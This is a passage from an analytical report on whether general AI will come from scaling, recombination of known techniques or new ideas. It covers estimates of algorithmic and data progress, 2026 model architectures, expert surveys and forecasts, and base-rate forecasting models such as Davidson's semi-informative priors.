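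Such errors could be large, because the budget for 2023 is about 130,000 times the roughly 10¹⁷ calculations used in the biggest LSTM runs. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range. The finding that the transformer contributed most of the tested gains is much more certain than any particular total.

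### A recombination that needed scale

The transformer makes it hard to divide the credit for AI progress between recombination and scaling. It accounts for most of the gains from better algorithms, and it was largely a recombination of known techniques, but most of its value appeared only as developers trained larger models. For a model trained with only about 10¹⁶ calculations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all algorithmic advances since 2012 produced a total gain of perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times they would expect from ten years of better chips.

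By the extrapolation, an LSTM trained on a 2023 budget would only have matched a transformer trained on 1/352 of it. Training budgets grew about 4.1 times a year, so the transformer's gain equals roughly four years of budget growth. That comparison understates the transformer's practical value, because training an enormous LSTM token by token would also have been extremely slow.

Algorithms can seem to improve steadily without new ideas, depending on the baseline researchers use. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger, their algorithms would seem to improve every year relative to an LSTM, because the gap widens with scale. They would show no improvement over a 2018 transformer. A forecaster who extended the first trend would wrongly assume that it came from a steady supply of new ideas.

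Studies whose data begin after the switch attribute most progress to compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to training compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold among those models. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Technique mattered more for small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

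These figures explain differences among recent models, but they can't show what the transformer contributed, because practically every developer used one by 2022. The data also end early in the era of reasoning models, and the compute formula counts only a model's size and the amount of text it trained on.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, up to 2026, to estimate the highest score that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, the limits estimated from older models still described later models well. In mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had added something that pre-training compute does not capture.

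Forethought argues that more compute would make good combinations easier to find, because the advantage of some designs grows with scale. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so researchers could hardly miss it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a design that will be excellent at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test, and researchers may drop it before running a larger one.

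Forethought concludes that limiting the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress more than people assumed, and that trying to slow algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing would work less well. Both conclusions assume that future improvements will resemble the transformer, and one large case is weak evidence for that. Forethought offers mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network, as a possible second case. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant gain of 2 times, but other studies estimate 7 or 20 times at large scale, and rising.

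### Better data

The research group Epoch AI draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) to argue that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages, while newer ones also learn from huge amounts of carefully chosen or machine-written mathematics, code and questions. Developers spend billions of dollars on this material.

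Epoch AI uses DistilBERT, a small model that learned by imitating a larger one, to illustrate what data can do. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

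The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues could not settle this because they measured how well models predicted one collection of text, and such scores are hard to compare when the training data differ. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided this problem by testing models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. They took one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the two.

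At 10¹⁹ calculations, using the newer data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and using the newer designs had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If these gains multiplied, the total would be 44 times. But the reported annual gain from both changes together, 1.57 times, compounds to only about 15 times over six years. In the ablations, too, the combined gain from several improvements was less than the product of their separate gains.

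This result conflicts with the case for the transformer less than it seems to, because the oldest design in the test, GPT-2, was already a transformer. The comparison therefore didn't cover the change from LSTMs. A fair reading is that one recombination, the transformer, made the largest difference up to about 2018, and that better data then improved models more than public design changes did, at least in small models.

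The advantage of better data may shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, but a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at small scale but stopped being worthwhile with enough compute. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing work on design, because much of it kept large training runs from breaking down. That made more compute usable but doesn't show up as an efficiency gain in a small test.

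Most of the data work tested was refinement, since developers were extracting and filtering text from the same web pages more carefully. Training one model on another's output is closer to recombination.

### How far the estimates disagree

Epoch AI collected published estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year, and their error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times. Its own best guess, which includes data and post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so each trend is based on few models. The 22,000-fold estimate also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which Epoch AI's author, who worked on that estimate too, acknowledges is clearly false. Correcting for this could reduce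 the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks that a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress combines five different things. The first is improvement in the core learning algorithm. He credits the transformer with a huge gain, followed by a further gain of perhaps 10 times between 2018 and 2026, or about 30 per cent a year. The second is techniques that let models handle long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. The third is tuning software to particular chips, which has a ceiling because nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip. The fourth is better data. The fifth is changes such as reasoning and the ability to handle images, which give models new abilities rather than making old ones more efficient.

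Byrnes suspects that some higher estimates count the same progress twice. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, finds that it can now use only 40 per cent, and then gets back to 60. Its engineers may call this a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who counts all the new chips as growth in compute has already counted that gain.

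As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that in 2026 matched GPT-2's performance for $73. GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. He tentatively attributed a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to tuning and 8 to data. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so this shows only that his account is possible. But when Patel and Han measured two of the four factors seven months later, they got 3.7 for designs and 12 for data, which is reasonably close given how different the tests were.

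Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without any extra compute. Progress took off in 49 per cent of the simulations. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. If many past efficiency gains happened only because compute was growing, the simulations with slower gains are the better guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing.

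### Design changes in 2026

Public models in 2026 are still based on the transformer. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes how the dominant approach has changed since 2018, from models fine-tuned for one task, to models that follow written examples, to chatbots trained on human feedback, and finally to reasoning models and agents. These changes were mostly in how developers trained and used transformers. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka remarks on how similar models from 2024 and 2025 are in structure to GPT-2.

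Raschka observes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that many of the newer changes reduce the computation and memory needed to process long texts. In the original transformer, every token attends to every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation for attention. The model also has to store keys and values for all the earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that compresses the stored keys and values and, in some layers, attends to only the most relevant ones. With a text of a million tokens, the larger version of the model needs 27 per cent of the calculations per token and 10 per cent of the storage that its predecessor needed.

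Other developers have brought recurrence back. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it after each token, much as an LSTM does. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 69 layers of a related type and 24 attention layers. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Gated DeltaNet lets its whole memory fade at one rate, while Kimi's version lets different parts fade at different rates.

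The change to Kimi's layer is a refinement, but the hybrid models recombine attention with the kind of processing that the 2017 transformer removed. Companies also borrow parts from one another. Raschka (2026) notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that, in Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced the attention in the 24 layers with a type DeepSeek had developed.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports several design changes, including an added memory module and an encoder-decoder split that nearly halves the computation needed to process a prompt. But DeepSeek's researchers write that their post-training involved "no algorithmic innovation" and that all the substantive changes were in the data. They built automated systems to produce more practice tasks and scaled up reinforcement learning on those tasks.

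All these examples come from companies that release their models' weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish much less about how their strongest models work, so one of them could already be using a new component that outsiders don't know about.

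## What AI researchers expect general AI to need

Researchers inside AI companies may know things that haven't been published, but the best-known survey on what general AI will need reached mostly academics.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield general AI, and 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students.

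The survey question covered every current approach, but later accounts described it more narrowly. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* describes it as a question about adding computing power and data to current models, and The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, refers to language models. The 76 per cent may describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If a third answered the questions on general AI, the 76 per cent would be about 120 people.

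The question also doesn't measure how many researchers expect general AI to come from recombination. Those who expect it to come from combining language models with an older technique would answer "unlikely", as would those who think it needs an undiscovered principle. Other answers suggest that many respondents had recombination in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 76.9 per cent rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important, and 61.8 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. Symbolic techniques are among the oldest in AI. The chapter on embodied AI says that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks".

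It was also unclear what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old, and respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether training them with more compute was scaling or something new.

### What has happened since

AI systems have improved much faster than most respondents probably expected. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. That month, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

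This weakens any claim that current methods can't produce new mathematics, but it doesn't show that the 76 per cent were wrong. The systems combined language models with reinforcement learning and software tools, and many of the new proofs came with versions for Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs. A respondent who expected learning and logic to work together could count these results as support.

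Newer surveys mostly cover dates or policy rather than what general AI still needs. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) explains that a June 2026 survey by LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, defined general AI as outperforming the top tenth of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median forecast for its arrival was 2050. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, a view they could hold whichever route to general AI they expected.

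### Three positions

The table lists dated statements by eight prominent people. The last column classifies their proposals using the definitions of the four routes, and some of the classifications are debatable.

| Person | Date | Missing ability | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | Perhaps nothing fundamental | Scaling |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Continual learning, long-term planning | Scaling, probably with one or two breakthroughs |
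| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | June 2026 | Longer memory, continual learning, robust decisions | Recombination or new components |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | 2025 | Explicit models of the world, reliable reasoning | Recombination |
| François Chollet, Ndea | 2025 | Adapting to unfamiliar problems | Recombination |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | November 2025 | Understanding of the physical world, planning | New component |
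| Richard Sutton, University of Alberta | September 2025 | Goals, and learning from its own experience | New component |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | Generalising as well as people do | New principle |

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still held his 2017 hypothesis that progress depends mainly on compute, the amount and quality of data, training time, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale, and much less on clever techniques. He argued that reinforcement learning now improves with scale much as pre-training did. In 2025 Todd similarly expected four things to keep driving progress until 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, extra compute when models are used, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have worked so far. But reasoning models combine pre-training with reinforcement learning, so this version of "scaling"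 already includes a good deal of recombination.

People who favour scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that exploit more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But Sutton doubts that language models are such a method. He told Patel that these models imitate what people write, whereas an intelligent agent has goals and learns from the consequences of its actions. Genewein and colleagues add that more compute isn't enough even in chess, where brute-force search fails and programs improve by searching more efficiently.

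Marcus and Chollet, who are usually called sceptics, both propose combining existing techniques. Marcus wants to join neural networks to symbolic systems. Chollet said in 2024 that the focus on language models had set back general AI by five to ten years, a remark repeated in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). He wants neural networks to guide a search for short programs, so that a system can assemble a solution to a problem it has never seen. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reviews attempts at the visual puzzles he designed to test this ability. It concludes that neither scaling nor new mechanisms are enough alone, and that the best systems combine learned representations, explicit composition and efficient search. *Position* (2026) proposes a different combination, with systems of agents replacing a single ever-larger model.

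LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. Sarma and colleagues trace his criticism of existing systems to a 2022 paper, which argued that they lacked world models and causal reasoning. His designs still use neural networks, so one could call them a recombination of known techniques. Sutskever comes closest to saying that a basic idea is missing. He told Patel that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, because models generalise far worse than people and another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform them.

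The table includes five people outside Google DeepMind who think scaling alone falls short. Only one of them, Sutskever, seems to point to an undiscovered principle, so AAAI's 76 per cent should not be taken as the share of researchers who think a breakthrough is needed.

### Scaling and paradigm shifts as separate paths

*From AGI to ASI*, the June 2026 report by Genewein, Legg and others at Google DeepMind, is about how AI might progress from general AI to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. The four paths it describes are scaling, paradigm shifts, groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI systems that improve AI. Progress on one path can speed up the others, and researchers may look harder for new paradigms if scaling reaches a limit.

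Scaling could run short of good text later this decade, and it could also run short of money, chips or energy. Developers can partly replace human text with simulations and machine-written data, and use income from AI to buy more hardware. Paradigm shifts need fewer resources, but nobody can extrapolate them from past data, and Genewein and colleagues call it nearly impossible to predict what they will be.

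These obstacles also apply before general AI exists, but one large advantage of scaling does not. Once a human-level system exists, a company could run millions of fast copies, which together might be superintelligent even if no single copy improved. But if a system lacks a necessary ability, all its copies would lack it too.

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that pre-training, fine-tuning and extra compute at the time of use are not enough for general AI, though they cite no survey. They expect researchers to add what is missing, such as continual learning, and call such additions "evolutions" of the current paradigm. They would call a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture, a paradigm shift.

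The boundary between an evolution and a paradigm shift depends partly on how many researchers already work on a topic, not on where its parts come from. The evolutions include retrieval systems, which already exist, and continual learning, which may need a component nobody has invented. The examples of paradigm shifts include analogue computing, which is older than digital computers, so a paradigm shift could still be a recombination of known techniques.

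Their "abstraction barrier", the possibility that today's models are very good at recombining human concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations, comes closer to a missing principle. They ask what a modern model could do if trained only on knowledge from before Newton, and think it highly improbable that it would arrive at general relativity. A weakness of this thought experiment is that no individual human went from pre-Newtonian physics to relativity either. Even if the barrier is real, it might not stop AI from doing most human work, which seldom requires a new basic concept.

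### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In August 2026 its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50 per cent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone comes roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

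Their main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the study. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version. It guessed that AI now caused about 80 per cent of the extra speed.

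Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI at 1.7 times, which is close to what a simple calculation gives:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The result is sensitive to both inputs. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. At the low end, the same formula gives 1.08, so AI would hardly have sped up progress.

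Under the group's own model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November had less than a 4 per cent chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Lifland and colleagues admit that the model was wrong and have no firm explanation, so they also used simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, while extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gives late 2027 and reported gains in productivity give mid-2028. These results are not fully independent, because several depend on recent data from the same company.

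The forecast assumes only that existing methods are enough to automate AI research, not that they are enough for general AI. The automated researchers could then find whatever is missing. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger form of scepticism, in which current designs may be unable to invent the designs that would reach general AI.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives early evidence for that stronger view. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Before the experiments, seven of the 12 coauthors surveyed expected that if the agents failed, the most likely cause would be shortcomings in creativity and judgement. However, two questions are a very small sample, and the agents used models from mid-2026.

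The new evidence has changed other minds, including Patel's. In 2025 he argued that general AI was not imminent because models couldn't learn on the job as people do. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), though many people remain sceptical. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), from the same month, describes a Stanford study that found scaling is reaching its limits. That could be true even if METR is right, because better algorithms can speed up progress while each extra unit of compute helps less.

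### The record of expert forecasts

Experts have made large errors in both directions.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves something like a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 (median) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Benjamin Todd, August 2025: 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
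| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Did not happen |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90 per cent of code by 2025 | Not by then |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Not by then |

The first three rows come from Todd, who found that most forecasters of the previous 18 months had underestimated the pace of progress and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Marcus had called a forecast of the progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". The last three rows come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which counted four misses among the five forecasts it had settled by September. It tracks the most prominent predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about experts in general.

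Individual experts also change their forecasts a good deal. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 and again in 2019 moved their date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. The AI Futures Project has revised its views in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. By November, the group thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

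Many experts have a stake in whether general AI needs more than scaling. Amodei and Hassabis run companies that spend heavily on scaling, while LeCun, Chollet and Sutskever founded companies to pursue alternatives. University researchers, who made up most of AAAI's respondents, can rarely afford the largest training runs, so they benefit if other kinds of research matter more. Commenters on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that its respondents came from a group with shared beliefs. Agreement within a group that shares interests or beliefs is weaker evidence than its size suggests, though its members may still be right.

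The forecasts in the table also concern what AI will do and when, so they don't test anyone's judgement about which route leads to general AI. Someone who was too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that general AI needs a new idea. Experts' lists of missing abilities are probably more useful than their overall verdicts, because a forecaster can check whether a known technique already provides each ability in a smaller or simpler system. Hassabis mentions continual learning, and it is also in Legg's report, so it would be a sensible ability to check first.

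## Estimating a base rate for general AI

Checking missing abilities one at a time is slow. A base rate can give forecasters a probability sooner, but it depends heavily on which past cases they count as comparable.

### Four reference classes

In the table, a "new idea" means a new component or a new principle.

| Reference class | Share that needed a new idea | Main weakness as a guide to general AI |
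|---|---|---|
| All American patents | At most 2% by technology codes, about 10% by new words | Most patents matter little |
| Highly cited patents | Anywhere from 5% to more than half | Nobody has measured how often patents with new components succeed |
| Transformative technologies | 3 of the 5 case histories | Tiny sample of dramatic inventions |
| Main advances in language models since 2017 | None, or one if the transformer counts as a new component | All come from one family of systems |

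The range for highly cited patents is so wide because the share from each route depends on both how many patents take that route and how often those patents become highly cited. The estimate in the last row depends on the starting date. Neural networks were a new component in the 1950s, so a longer history of AI would include more new ideas. The AAAI survey doesn't settle the question either, because it didn't separate recombination from new ideas.

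### A worked estimate

We can sort the possibilities by the most novel thing that general AI still needs as of December 2026. Scaling and refinement share a row because they usually occur together. The numbers in the estimate are illustrative.

We start with a 40 per cent probability that general AI will depend on new ideas. This is far above the patent figure because general AI would be a transformative technology, but below the 60 per cent from the five case histories because they probably exaggerate the role of new ideas.

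Two facts about AI's record then change these probabilities. Existing methods improved very quickly through 2026, which is more likely if they are close to sufficient for general AI. But nobody has built general AI despite years of rapid growth in compute, which is more likely if something is missing. The second fact also partly corrects for selection bias, since nearly all the past cases are technologies that worked.

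| Most novel thing needed | Starting probability | Chance of such fast progress | Chance of no general AI yet | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling or refinement | 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.080 | 21% |
| Recombination | 40% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.168 | 45% |
| New component | 30% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 29% |
| New principle | 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 5% |

Each updated probability is the row's product divided by 0.376, the sum of the products. The probability that general AI needs a new idea falls only from 40 to 34 per cent, because one of the two facts raises it and the other lowers it.

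The next table repeats the calculation with other choices. The patent row starts with 42 per cent for refinement, 56 per cent for recombination and 2 per cent for new ideas. The rows for the case histories and the ten large performance jumps add one imaginary case to each route, because a route that starts at zero would stay at zero whatever the evidence.

| Choice | Scaling or refinement | Recombination | New component | New principle | Any new idea |
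|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 21% | 45% | 29% | 5% | 34% |
| Ignore the fast progress | 13% | 37% | 36% | 13% | 49% |
| Ignore the absence of general AI | 30% | 44% | 22% | 4% | 26% |
| Start from all patents | 41% | 57% | 1% | Under 1% | 2% |
| Start from the five case histories | 13% | 42% | 24% | 20% | 44% |
| Start from the ten large jumps | 70% | 8% | 14% | 8% | 22% |

The estimated chance that general AI needs a new idea ranges from 2 to 49 per cent, or from 22 to 49 per cent without the patent row, which is the least credible because it treats general AI like an ordinary invention. Recombination is the most likely route in every row except the last, where the measures of height, length and size make scaling more likely. Whether something counts as a new component or a recombination depends on how finely someone describes the system, so the total for any new idea is no more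 reliable than that judgement.

### How soon a missing idea could arrive

A technology that needs a new idea isn't necessarily far off. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) makes this argument against people who say that language models can't become general AI and conclude that there is plenty of time.

Alexander asks how different the new paradigm would have to be, and compares AI systems to species on an evolutionary tree. Even the systems that LeCun and Marcus propose would draw on deep learning, so they would share a fairly recent ancestor with today's chatbots.

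To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within t years if that share is at least T ÷ (T + t), so the probability is

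t ÷ (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of a comparable advance within three years is 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25 per cent. The chance of an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is about 25 per cent within five years. He notes that people who expect language models to be enough for general AI often forecast it in three to five years too.

The result depends on which advances count. The table uses Alexander's own list of landmarks.

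| Latest advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 60% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 25% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 16% |
| Multi-layer neural networks, 1967 | 59 years | 5% |

The transformer was largely a recombination, so the 25 per cent is really an estimate for another recombination of that importance. Anyone who thinks AI lacks a new principle, as Sutskever seems to, should probably use one of the lower rows. (Sempere's 0.6 per cent a year is no substitute, because it concerns large jumps in performance, which often come from scaling.)

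It is also doubtful that waiting times follow the rule. One day after the transformer appeared, the formula would have given an even chance of an equally important advance by the next day. The formula works better for older advances, but Alexander's list is too short to test it. In 1976, when multi-layer networks were nine years old, it would have given a 25 per cent chance of a successor within three years. Modern deep learning arrived 34 years after 1976. The formula gives a 21 per cent chance of a wait at least that long, so this gap doesn't refute it.

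Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the formula implies. The easiest ideas may be gone, but far more people do AI research than before, and AI systems can now help them. He also expects little delay between finding a new paradigm and using it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

The formula also doesn't account for whether the next paradigm will be the one general AI needs. If only one such advance in three would supply what is missing, the chance of getting the right one within three years falls from 25 to roughly 8 per cent. Combining this with the 34 per cent from the worked estimate gives a 31 per cent chance that a missing idea will still be delaying general AI in late 2029. If any advance of that size would be enough, the chance is 26 per cent.

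Continual learning is a useful test case. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience in a benchmark based on a complex board game. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about the reason. One cited Byrnes's argument that a system trained by imitation can't become a true continual learner, and called this the main bottleneck. Another thought the obstacle was mostly commercial, because developers replace their models every few months and a company that had let its copy learn on the job would have to start again with each upgrade.

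The commercial explanation fits another of Alexander's arguments, that AI companies have little reason to pursue new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried the proposals they already had. This assumes that one of those proposals would work, in which case general AI may need only recombination.

### Davidson's priors

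Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that general AI did not exist yet. He defines general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He uses this scenario to find a reasonable starting probability for general AI before considering how capable AI has become.

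He starts with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AI, the rule treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20 per cent. Alexander's formula, 16 ÷ (64 + 16), also gives 20 per cent.

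Davidson rejects this figure because the rule implies a 50 per cent chance of building general AI in the first year of research, and 91 per cent in the first ten. Ambitious projects almost never succeed that fast. He therefore chooses a lower chance for the first year, 1/N. In the simplest version of his model, the chance for the next year after T failures is 1 ÷ (N + T). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next t years gives a probability of success of

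t ÷ (T + t + N − 1)

With N = 300, the chance by 2036 falls from 20 to 4 per cent. The same correction lowers Alexander's estimate. His list has a seven-year gap between modern deep learning and the transformer. If that gap is typical, N is 8, and the chance of a successor to the transformer within three years is 3 ÷ 19, or 16 per cent.

Davidson based the value of N on four reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested first-year chance | Davidson's view of the evidence |
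|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300, or 1/50 if optimistic | Most informative |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

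For the first class, he lists 11 successes with a median time to completion of 75 years and lowers the estimate because the list leaves out failures. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AI research the least.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Counting years gives a 4 per cent chance of general AI by 2036, counting growth in research effort gives 8 per cent, and counting growth in compute gives 15 per cent, because compute was growing quickly. Davidson combined these approaches, gave some weight to general AI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent by 2036.

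A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson doesn't claim that research is literally a series of identical trials, and he also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Their estimates were much lower early on, but within a factor of two of his main model's after a few decades. The commenter is right that the chance of success in the first year is mostly a judgement, and Davidson says it affects the result more than any other input.

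### The Median Group's count of insights

The Median Group's model comes closer to estimating how many ideas are missing. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasts from about 2022, the group listed past discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. It then combined the resulting rate with a probability distribution for the fraction of necessary insights that researchers have already found.

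The guess about that fraction largely determines the answer. As an invented example, suppose researchers have found 80 insights and add two a year. If they have found 80 per cent of the insights they need, the remaining 20 will take 10 years. If they have found 40 per cent, the rest will take 60 years, and if they have found 8 per cent, 460 years. The group's default distribution gives a good deal of weight to small fractions, so its median date falls after 3000.

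Epoch AI's review compared both forecasts with a well-known one by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain and evolution as reference points to estimate how much compute general AI would need.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group's insights | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Davidson's priors | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Cotra's compute estimate | 8% | 47% | 78% |

Epoch AI's staff gave the insights model only 3 per cent of their total weight. Its straight-line projection could be too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if more research speeds up discovery. The model also assumes that compute cannot substitute for insights, which fits the record since 2017 poorly because most of the transformer's value appeared only when developers scaled it up.

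None of these forecasts has failed yet, but the two low ones now look much too low. Davidson's method ignored how far AI systems were from general AI. He warned in 2021 that this probably made his near-term figures too high, but it now makes them too low. With N = 300 and only calendar years counted, his formula gives a 0.8 per cent chance of general AI over the next three years. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

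Davidson intended his figures as a starting point, to be updated with further evidence. To raise the probability of general AI by 2036 from 8 to 50 per cent, the progress since 2020 would have to be about 11.5 times as likely if general AI is coming by then as if it isn't. That requires strong evidence, but AI's recent record in mathematics and software makes it reasonable to think the evidence is strong enough.

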